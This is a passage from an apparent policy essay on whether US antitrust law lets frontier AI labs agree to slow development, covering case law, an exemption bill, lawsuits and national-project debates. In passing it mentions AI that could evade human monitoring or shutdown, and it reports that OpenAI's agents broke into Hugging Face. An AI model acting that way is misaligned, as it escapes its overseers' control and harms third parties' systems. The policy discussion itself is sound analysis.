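The argument for the per se rule begins with the form of the agreement, in which competitors promise each other to produce less or to delay production. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output without further inquiry because such limits are so likely to harm competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that labs would struggle to design a pause that avoids the rule. A pause works only if labs commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and penalise defectors, and all of these features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

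Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Holland & Knight also cite *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court condemned the boycott outright, although higher fees might have given those clients better representation.

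The argument for applying the rule of reason is that courts have never judged an agreement like this one. In *NCAA*, the Court declined to apply the per se rule to a limit on televised college football because teams must agree on some rules before they can sell a competition, though it then struck down the limit under the rule of reason. Courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. Labs could argue that a temporary limit to prevent a catastrophe is such a case, and that the catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. Competition for customers does little to protect those people. But badly designed bridges also kill people who never hired the engineers, so the difference from the engineers' case is mainly one of scale.

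The design of the agreement could also affect which legal test applies. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs pause work on similar models until the developer has dealt with the danger. If the labs promise each other to pause, the agreement looks like a plain restriction on output. They have a better argument that the rule of reason applies if each lab signs a separate contract with the same independent auditor, who runs fixed tests and triggers the pauses.

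A government broker could take the auditor's place, but separate contracts wouldn't protect the labs from antitrust liability. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all of them. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had conspired, although there was no direct evidence of an agreement among them. It was enough that each went along with the plan knowing that the others had been invited too.

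Even if labs persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason, they could still lose. That test considers benefits to competition, and the engineers' case suggests that public safety doesn't count as one. The labs would need to argue in market terms, perhaps that customers won't buy from an industry they can't trust. The case could last for years and end in triple damages. Under present law, a court would probably strike down a bare agreement to slow development. A pause that an independent auditor triggers after a failed test would have a better chance of surviving, but few companies would want to be the first to try it.

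### Official encouragement and legal duties

Officials can't make an illegal agreement legal by welcoming it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had propped up petrol prices by buying surplus fuel. They argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval would not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for obtaining it and the companies hadn't used it.

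Government encouragement still has some practical value, since an administration that asks labs to slow down is unlikely to prosecute them for doing so. But states and customers can sue, and the next administration may take a different view. The White House accord therefore gives its signatories no antitrust defence. The June order on testing before release doesn't provide one either. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. A lab may lawfully choose to give officials 30 days with its model, but if several labs agree among themselves to do so, they can't claim that the order required it.

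If a statute orders every lab to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next, each lab is obeying the government rather than keeping a promise to its rivals. Felstead writes that compliance with a binding mandate is plainly not a conspiracy. Neither Amodei's proposed waiting period nor the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth in capabilities would need an antitrust exemption. But the protection would cover only what the law requires. If the law required 60 days and the labs agreed on 90, they would have to defend the extra 30.

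Labs may also campaign together for such a law. Since *Noerr* (1961), a case about railroads that lobbied for laws against trucking companies, the Supreme Court has held that joint petitions to government don't violate the Sherman Act, even when the petitioners want less competition.

### Existing protections

Congress and the agencies have already created several forms of protection for cooperation between competitors.

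*Joint research.* Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984, when supporters complained that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. The act guarantees that courts will judge contracts for qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Participants that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit damages to actual losses, rather than three times that amount. Experiments, prototype tests and exchanges of research information can all qualify, so a contract between two labs to test each other's models probably would too. Just Security objects that AI researchers often need to cooperate too quickly for a formal contract.

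A pacing agreement doesn't qualify under the act because it would limit participants' research outside the venture, and the act excludes most restrictions of that kind. The act also excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or supply their products.

A company can request a business review letter from the Justice Department, asking whether it would challenge a specific plan. The department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, decline to say, or warn that it might. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. But a favourable letter doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. Reviews often take months, so they suit a permanent arrangement, such as a shared test, better than an emergency pause.

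In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. The statement covers technical material, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output or strategic plans. It describes how the two agencies intend to enforce the law, so it doesn't bind other plaintiffs, although Mondaq notes that such guidance can persuade courts.

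Companies were still uneasy, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The act says that private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators, defensive measures or related help for cybersecurity purposes. Unlike the agencies' statement, it gives companies a defence against private lawsuits. Labs could use it to warn each other of attacks on their systems. It wouldn't cover most discussions of a model that could help someone design a pathogen, and it doesn't permit companies to agree to delay products.

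The 2015 act is also temporary. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and short extensions then kept it in force through September 30, 2026. Mondaq still cited it in October without mentioning a lapse or a renewal. A lab planning to rely on it would need to confirm that Congress had extended it again.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the existing law most likely to cover pacing. It lets the president, or an official acting for him, bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements when conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence. The act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the FTC's chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The antitrust agencies then monitor how companies carry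 out the agreement.

A company sued under antitrust law can defend itself by proving that it acted within the agreement's terms, unless it aimed to violate the antitrust laws. Most powers in the Defense Production Act expire unless Congress renews them, but Section 708 remains in force because Congress exempted it.

No court has decided whether Section 708 could cover a slowdown. Governments have used it to increase or organise supply, such as that of medical equipment during the pandemic. Plaintiffs could argue that holding back American AI weakens the national defence. But the text seems broad enough to cover a slowdown if a president found that uncontrolled AI agents threatened power grids or banks. Section 708 comes closer than any other existing law to creating a broker, because an official convenes the companies, oversees their talks and can protect their agreements. It does not require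 companies to join or to report their capabilities.

### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could also consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC had issued in 2000. These described "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume that a collaboration was lawful. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. Another covered research ventures that faced at least three independent rival efforts.

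Two of the five leading American labs could have met the second condition for joint research, since three would remain outside, but all five together could not. The zones therefore suited cooperation between a few labs, while a pacing agreement needs all the leaders to join. The zones also never protected the kinds of agreement that courts condemn outright.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In the first half of 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Law Reform Institute and others asked the agencies to address AI, according to Just Security. By August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, and in September Woodward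 said the Justice Department was considering some.

New guidelines could quickly reassure labs that want to share threat data or test each other's models. They could also describe when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. But the guidelines couldn't make a pause lawful, or stop a state or a customer from challenging it.

### The case for a new safe harbor

The main argument for a safe harbor is that fear of lawsuits stops labs from doing things that are probably legal. Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation would survive a challenge. But a lab's lawyers must weigh the cost of a long case and the chance of losing it against benefits that go largely to the public, so the cautious answer is to refuse. Just Security reports that employees of leading labs often say off the record that their lawyers' concerns are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. The law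 may also favour larger labs, which can more easily afford a legal review every time their researchers want to talk to a competitor.

Supporters cite cybersecurity as a precedent. Antitrust concerns had also made companies hesitant to share threat information, and the agencies and Congress addressed those concerns in 20 months. Just Security concedes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may not have greatly changed what antitrust law permitted, but the act was valuable because it made clear to companies what they could share.

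It is hard to tell how much cooperation this fear prevents. Much of the evidence comes from the labs, which would benefit from an exemption, and Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also keep them from cooperating. Existing law didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's public models, or Frontier Model Forum members from agreeing in 2025 to share information.

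Pacing carries a serious legal risk, so reassurance from officials isn't enough. Felstead proposes amending the joint research act to permit limits on output that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. Under the amendment, courts would probably judge labs by the rule of reason, and the damages labs could owe would be limited. Whether safety counts as a benefit would remain unsettled unless Congress explicitly said that it does.

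Felstead opposes any general release from antitrust law. He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that orders labs to stop at set capability thresholds, though he considers one unlikely in the near term. Some labs appear to want more freedom than he would allow. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

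### The Schiff–Banks bill

Congress already has a narrower proposal. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsor in the House. It would create an exemption, a statute that takes defined conduct out of the antitrust laws altogether. It applies to six risks, namely the potential for AI to:

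- be stolen, copied, weaponised or developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health and safety;
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down;
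- improve itself, or help other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of those dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would let companies exchange information and help each other, including with staff, software and hardware, to deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit AI's "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation". The bill would therefore cover pacing if its exclusive purpose is to reduce the listed risks. An earlier Law Reform Institute draft, from May 2025, covered only information and assistance.

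The bill covers self-improvement that could lead to a loss of control, so Amodei's limit on using AI to build its successors fits well. A slowdown to give workers time to find new jobs would not qualify. Before an agreed delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. A notice that cited only the speed of progress would probably fail.

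The companies wouldn't need the department's approval, so they could begin as soon as they sent the notice. The department would have to keep the notice confidential and could use it only to decide whether to ask a court to stop the agreement. Officials couldn't use it to compare the labs or to adjust the limit as models improved. The bill would let labs make a pacing agreement among themselves, but it wouldn't create a broker or provide for anyone to check that the labs were keeping their promises.

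If sued, the labs would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk. The bill tolerates other purposes only if they account for no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action. This could be difficult to show, because a lab that slows down together with its rivals may also save money on chips and, if it is ahead, protect its lead. A court would decide whether these benefits were purposes or side effects, but only after the labs had slowed down. If they lost, they would owe ordinary antitrust damages.

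The bill explicitly bars companies from using the exchange of information as cover for price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it has no matching sentence for agreed delays. The main safeguard against abuse there is the exclusive-purpose requirement. A Just Security article by the developers of the Law Reform Institute's proposal argues that the bill's conditions together make abuse highly unlikely. The institute advised the bill's sponsors.

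Even if an agreement met every condition, the attorney general could also stop it by showing that it would probably increase the covered risks overall. One of those risks is that China or another listed country develops AI that threatens the United States. An administration that disliked pacing could argue that a slowdown by American labs would help those countries get ahead. The exemption would therefore protect a pacing agreement better from private plaintiffs than from an administration that opposed it.

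The exemption could also have passed as part of the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. The Congressional Record for July 13 lists an amendment to the Senate's version by Schiff and Banks that may have been this proposal. It lay "on the table", meaning that senators had filed it but not yet taken it up.

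The defence bill then met opposition for other reasons. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) noted in mid-November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text. On December 1, Lau and colleagues reported that members were still trying to add limits on chip exports to the bill. The exemption had therefore not become law through the bill by then.

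## The case against an antitrust exemption

Critics of an exemption include antitrust officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations, smaller AI companies, and people who want much stricter regulation of AI. Some argue that existing law already permits genuine safety work. Others fear that an exemption would protect the largest labs from smaller rivals. Still others think that companies should not set the pace of AI, even if competition law allows it.

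### Whether the labs need an exemption

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said in September 2026 that AI companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that they need no exemption to work together on safety because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq also quotes Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, who said that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that those laws can deal with dangerous or defective products. Stanley Woodward, speaking for the Trump administration, suggested much the same when he offered worried labs a meeting.

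At least one leading lab seems to agree. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google, and Sam Altman wrote that the company didn't have to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

An antitrust exemption may be harmful as well as unnecessary. If labs can already legally share threat data and test each other's models, they don't need an exemption to do either. An exemption would newly permit only conduct that a court would otherwise have condemned, perhaps with good reason.

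Supporters reply that even legal conduct can be expensive to defend, and Lawfare argues that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter a cautious company. Officials can ease that fear by explaining what they would not prosecute, so these concerns are a better argument for guidance than for an exemption.

The critics' case is harder to make for pacing. Kanter's claim that labs don't need to coordinate implies that each can be careful by itself, but supporters answer that a lab that slows down alone loses ground. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the July "Pacing the Frontier" letter on the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". According to Lawfare, Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

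Such a promise requires nothing of Anthropic until its rivals accept. But if the pressure is as strong as the labs claim, existing law lets them do everything except what Amodei most wants.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four days after Altman wrote that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI). They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

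*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer. They say that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted it the same day, and that Lehane's remark about talks confirmed the agreement. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

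The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

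In their defence, the companies can point out that Musk's "Dario is right" is weak evidence of a contract, and that neither he nor Altman endorsed Amodei's whole plan. But the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* lost even though there was no direct evidence of an agreement.

Subscribers must also prove that the alleged agreement harmed them. In a separate case, consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The *Buist* plaintiffs would have to show that better models would have reached them sooner without the agreement. The several delays the labs have announced may help the plaintiffs, but each lab can say that it made its own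 decision.

Two other cases in the same update bear on collecting labs' confidential reports. In July, a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had given private data on prices and occupancy to the same software company and largely followed its recommendations. The court thought this could plausibly amount to an illegal agreement. A different appeals court, which covers California, rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. If labs sent private reports to an industry body and then followed its advice on pace, plaintiffs would probably compare them to the Atlantic City hotels.

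*Buist* is still at an early stage. In October, SpaceXAI was trying to leave the joint case and take its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In the latest reported ruling, in mid-November, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other companies. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) still called the case a proposed class action. The ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement, or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

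The suit supports both sides of the argument over exemptions. It shows that officials' reassurances don't stop private plaintiffs from suing. But these plaintiffs are challenging a slowdown, not a shared test, which fits Kanter's view that the antitrust risk of ordinary safety work is fairly low.

### Protecting the leaders from competition

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to entry that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington on September 15. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

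Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, wrote that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't set the rules for AI under an antitrust waiver.

A simple example shows what the leaders could gain. Two labs each earn $10 billion a year from their models, before development costs, and each spends $8 billion developing new ones to keep up with the other, leaving a profit of $2 billion. If both halve their spending, neither gives customers a reason to switch, and each lab's profit rises to $6 billion. If only one halves its spending and loses $5 billion of sales to its rival, its profit falls to $1 billion while the rival's rises to $7 billion.

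The supporters' main point holds in this example, because neither lab can slow down alone without falling behind. But the labs would want to slow down together even if their models were perfectly safe, and their customers would then just wait longer for better ones. A court would therefore struggle to tell whether a pacing agreement was a safety measure or a cartel by asking whether the labs needed each other's cooperation, because they would need it either way.

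A slowdown across all labs also tends to preserve their ranking. Labs usually overtake each other by releasing a better model, so with fewer releases, the third-placed lab has fewer chances to become first.

Whether the leaders also gain against outsiders depends on who has to slow down. Many of their cheaper competitors offer open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and run on their own machines. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla in September that these models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Suppose the gap is exactly four months and the leading labs agree to develop at half speed. If the open-weight developers continue at full speed, they catch up in eight months. If a law makes everyone go at half speed, the open-weight developers need eight months instead of four to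 reach where the leaders are today, which doubles the leaders' head start.

An exemption alone would thus be a poor way for leading labs to protect their position, because those that used it to slow down would give up their lead. Some outsiders might slow down too, because they build on what the leader has already shown, released or leaked, but the leaders would still lose ground. Ferguson's suspicion makes more sense for the combination he described, in which an exemption lets the leaders agree on a pace and regulation then imposes it on everyone else. Unfortunately, supporters of pacing want the same combination for safety reasons, since a slowdown achieves little if other developers ignore it.

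Shared safety standards can also hurt smaller companies by raising their costs. A $20 million annual audit takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20 percent at one with $100 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this argument about the audits that Amodei wants, and suggests holding companies liable for the harm their products do, because the cost of liability depends on the harm rather than the amount of paperwork. It also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry into the American airline industry and approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

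Lawmakers can limit this problem by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, applies only above 10^26 computing operations, and a company that can pay for a training run that large can probably pay for an audit. Liability also has a limit, since no company can pay more in damages than it owns, and the damages from the disasters that worry Amodei could easily exceed that.

A standard's content can be a bigger obstacle to competitors than the cost of meeting it. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a rival's model passes. For example, open-weight models would fail a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Users can also strip out the training that makes such a model refuse harmful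 requests, so the rule would protect the public from a real danger, but it would also remove the leaders' cheapest competitors. American carmakers once worked together on pollution controls, and the Justice Department later accused them of conspiring to delay those controls. That case is a warning about letting competitors decide such matters among themselves.

### What the labs stand to gain

Critics often point to the labs' finances. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide. Townhall puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 through 2025 at $10 billion to $15 billion, and OpenAI's expected loss in 2026 at about $14 billion. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American labs called for pacing just as Chinese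 open-weight models were undercutting their prices.

These interests don't refute the argument for pacing. Who benefits doesn't determine whether swarms of AI agents are dangerous or whether a lab that slows down alone loses ground. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. The critics don't generally accuse the labs of lying. Von Thun thinks many of the labs' views on safety are "very genuinely held", and Loke believes the labs have both safety and commercial concerns.

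A slowdown also might not help a company sell shares. Investors who value Anthropic at $1.4 trillion presumably expect it to grow very fast, and warnings that AI could take over the internet may worry them. Some of the labs' restraint has already required sacrifices. On November 30, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for stricter rules and cited their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models (Grande 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

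The labs' interests matter when outsiders have to take their word for something. Only the labs know how much useful cooperation their lawyers have blocked, or whether a particular delay was for safety or because a model wasn't selling. Legislators should discount the labs' claims about such things, and be even more wary of letting them draft an exemption's terms. A broker with access to the labs' internal records could check some of these claims years before a court would.

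### Who should set the pace

Even if an exemption brought no company a commercial benefit, it would leave private companies deciding how fast a dangerous technology advances. Karpf (2026) objects to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, although he thinks that Amodei is sincere and that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they hindered it.

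Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators a lab invites depend on its goodwill. They may also hope to work there, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less, the good ones will leave for the labs, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from the labs' investors. Karpf thinks the evaluators would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

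Karpf also cites a critic who concluded that METR, the nonprofit Amodei suggested as an evaluator, has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. David Sacks, who wants far less regulation than Karpf does, likewise called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

Hanley and Rao (2026) take a similar position in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in Washington Monthly. They call the request for an exemption a ruse and accept structured safety talks between the companies only as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

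Mondaq's advice to companies suggests how such talks could work without an exemption. The companies would define the subject narrowly, exclude competitively sensitive information, and set rules for who may take part. They would check whether the results could shut out other companies, and each would still make its own decisions. Labs could write a common test or warn each other about an attack this way, but they couldn't agree on a pace, because they would no longer be deciding independently.

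Some groups have asked the courts to act as the public authority. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models, and that they argue no industry has a right "to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". Florida has separately asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Four companies are therefore being sued by different plaintiffs both for allegedly slowing down and for not stopping. A court order would have the force that Karpf wants, but it would bind only the companies in the case, and a judge is badly placed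 to adjust a limit on the pace of development as models improve.

Supporters of pacing can accept most of Karpf's argument, and Amodei himself has since asked for a binding law. They disagree with Karpf mainly about what to do until such a law exists. Supporters see an exemption as a way to start now, while the president calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Karpf would answer that an agreement without public enforcement won't restrain anyone for long. The earlier example supports him, because a lab in it earns $7 billion by breaking an agreement and $6 billion by keeping it.

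A government broker would meet this objection only if it had real power. Under a waiver alone, the labs would choose the limit and judge their own compliance, and an official who merely chaired the meetings would change little. If the official could read the labs' reports, set the limit and punish violations, the public would be setting the pace. But the labs would then be obeying a regulator and would hardly need an exemption.

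The critics also disagree about what should happen instead. Karpf wants binding rules and more aggressive enforcement, while Ferguson is suspicious of the labs partly because they are asking for rules. If Congress followed Ferguson in refusing both the exemption and regulation, each lab could still slow down alone, but it would have the same commercial reasons not to as it does now.

### The Chamber of Commerce's experts

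In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts with varied politics whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prints unsigned extracts from the experts' answers but doesn't tally the answers, so it shows the range of opinion better than how common each view was.

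Almost none of the experts wanted Congress to write an exemption for AI, and none thought a safety justification should excuse everything. Several distrusted Congress in particular. One expected a statute to become obsolete as the technology changed and preferred guidance, which the agencies could amend or withdraw. Another pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

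The experts disagreed about whether existing law is enough without guidance. The most common view was that no exemption is needed but guidance would help, such as quick replies to companies that ask the Justice Department or the FTC about a specific plan, though one expert who held this view had little confidence in today's agencies. The Justice Department issued AI guidance on December 3, but it concerns how prosecutors judge companies' compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). Other experts would leave the law alone. One admitted that fear of lawsuits might prevent some useful cooperation, but thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within the present rules. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the incentive to protect the public.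 At least one expert was open to an exemption as well as guidance, and feared a slippery slope if companies coordinated explicitly without either.

The experts also differed over whether safety can count in a company's favour. One thought that the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another replied that weighing lost competition against safety is beyond the agencies' remit and expertise, and that the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case arguably forbids it. The expert added that allowing it could let many other social and economic goals into antitrust law, but still preferred guidance to an exemption. If the Supreme Court has ruled out safety as a defence, however, the agencies can't restore it by issuing guidance, and labs that want to slow down together would need an exemption from Congress.

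## The case that coordination creates one national competitor

The antitrust critics worry about what labs would do with permission to coordinate. A different worry concerns what the government would do with labs that had learned to work together. On this view, officials who began by arranging a slowdown could end up with a national competitor: a country's labs acting as one contestant against other states, whether by merger, pooling or direction from government. The argument has four steps:

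1. A government needs a reason to suspend competition between its labs, and the reason people accept most easily is rivalry with another state.
2. The labs' confidential reports show officials where the nation's strength lies, such as which lab has the best hacking model and which has spare chips.
3. Channels built for safety, such as regular meetings and evaluators inside the labs, can then carry resources and orders.
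4. The combined effort serves military and intelligence aims that no lab had when it was only trying to sell a product.

Nobody has to intend this outcome. An official who wants careful labs and one who wants better cyber weapons could both support the first three steps. Much of the argument's material comes from three works on national AI projects, none of which considers a broker that works from confidential reports.

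### For and against a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case for a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people. He expects the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He says the government wouldn't have to own the labs, which could work for it as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or join it and the big cloud companies in a joint venture.

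Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes such a project necessary, because no private company could keep out Chinese spies who had made its models their top target. He also thinks a democratic government, not a chief executive, should command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence. His argument about safety resembles the case for a broker. Competing labs might all rush through the most dangerous period, and they would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead" on safety. But he also wants the project to race ahead now, with the best scientists and every available chip, so that its lead is large enough to let it slow down later.

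Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that an American project would ever have a lead it could use. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival. If Chinese spies could infiltrate the project, China would keep pace by stealing the results. If they couldn't, China would have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project finished. China might hold back if it thought it could still win, but it would think so only if the race were too close for either side to spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

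Katzke and Futerman describe two more dangers that follow from the same assumptions. An AI gives one state a decisive advantage only if its abilities grow very fast, and that speed would leave little time to work out how to control it. And the few people in charge of a system that can defeat any foreign army could also overpower everyone at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that two such states are like the fearful labs described earlier, which race only because they expect the other to. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Their printed table mistakenly swaps the last two payoffs, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the other state did. With the corrected payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than one-in-nine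 likely to do the same. They therefore think that even imperfect checks on compliance could sustain a treaty.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note from a research group, weighs a single project against several. A single project would face less competition at home, although teams inside it might still race each other. It would probably have better security than any one company, but it would also attract more determined spies. If pooling computing power gave the United States a bigger lead over China, the country would be better able to slow down later. But China might respond by speeding up, and a project that politicians had promoted as a way to beat China would be politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

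Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be harmful overall, because it would concentrate too much power. It stresses that this is very uncertain, and that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. Aschenbrenner trusts that the courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders would restrain a national project, as they already restrain the army. Forethought replies that rules for such a project would be a matter of policy, and asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. If there were several projects, each would have rivals with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct.

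A project run by several countries would at least not be a national competitor. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects work on that idea, but most of it comes from a line of research the group doesn't currently plan to continue.

### Rivalry as a reason to suspend competition

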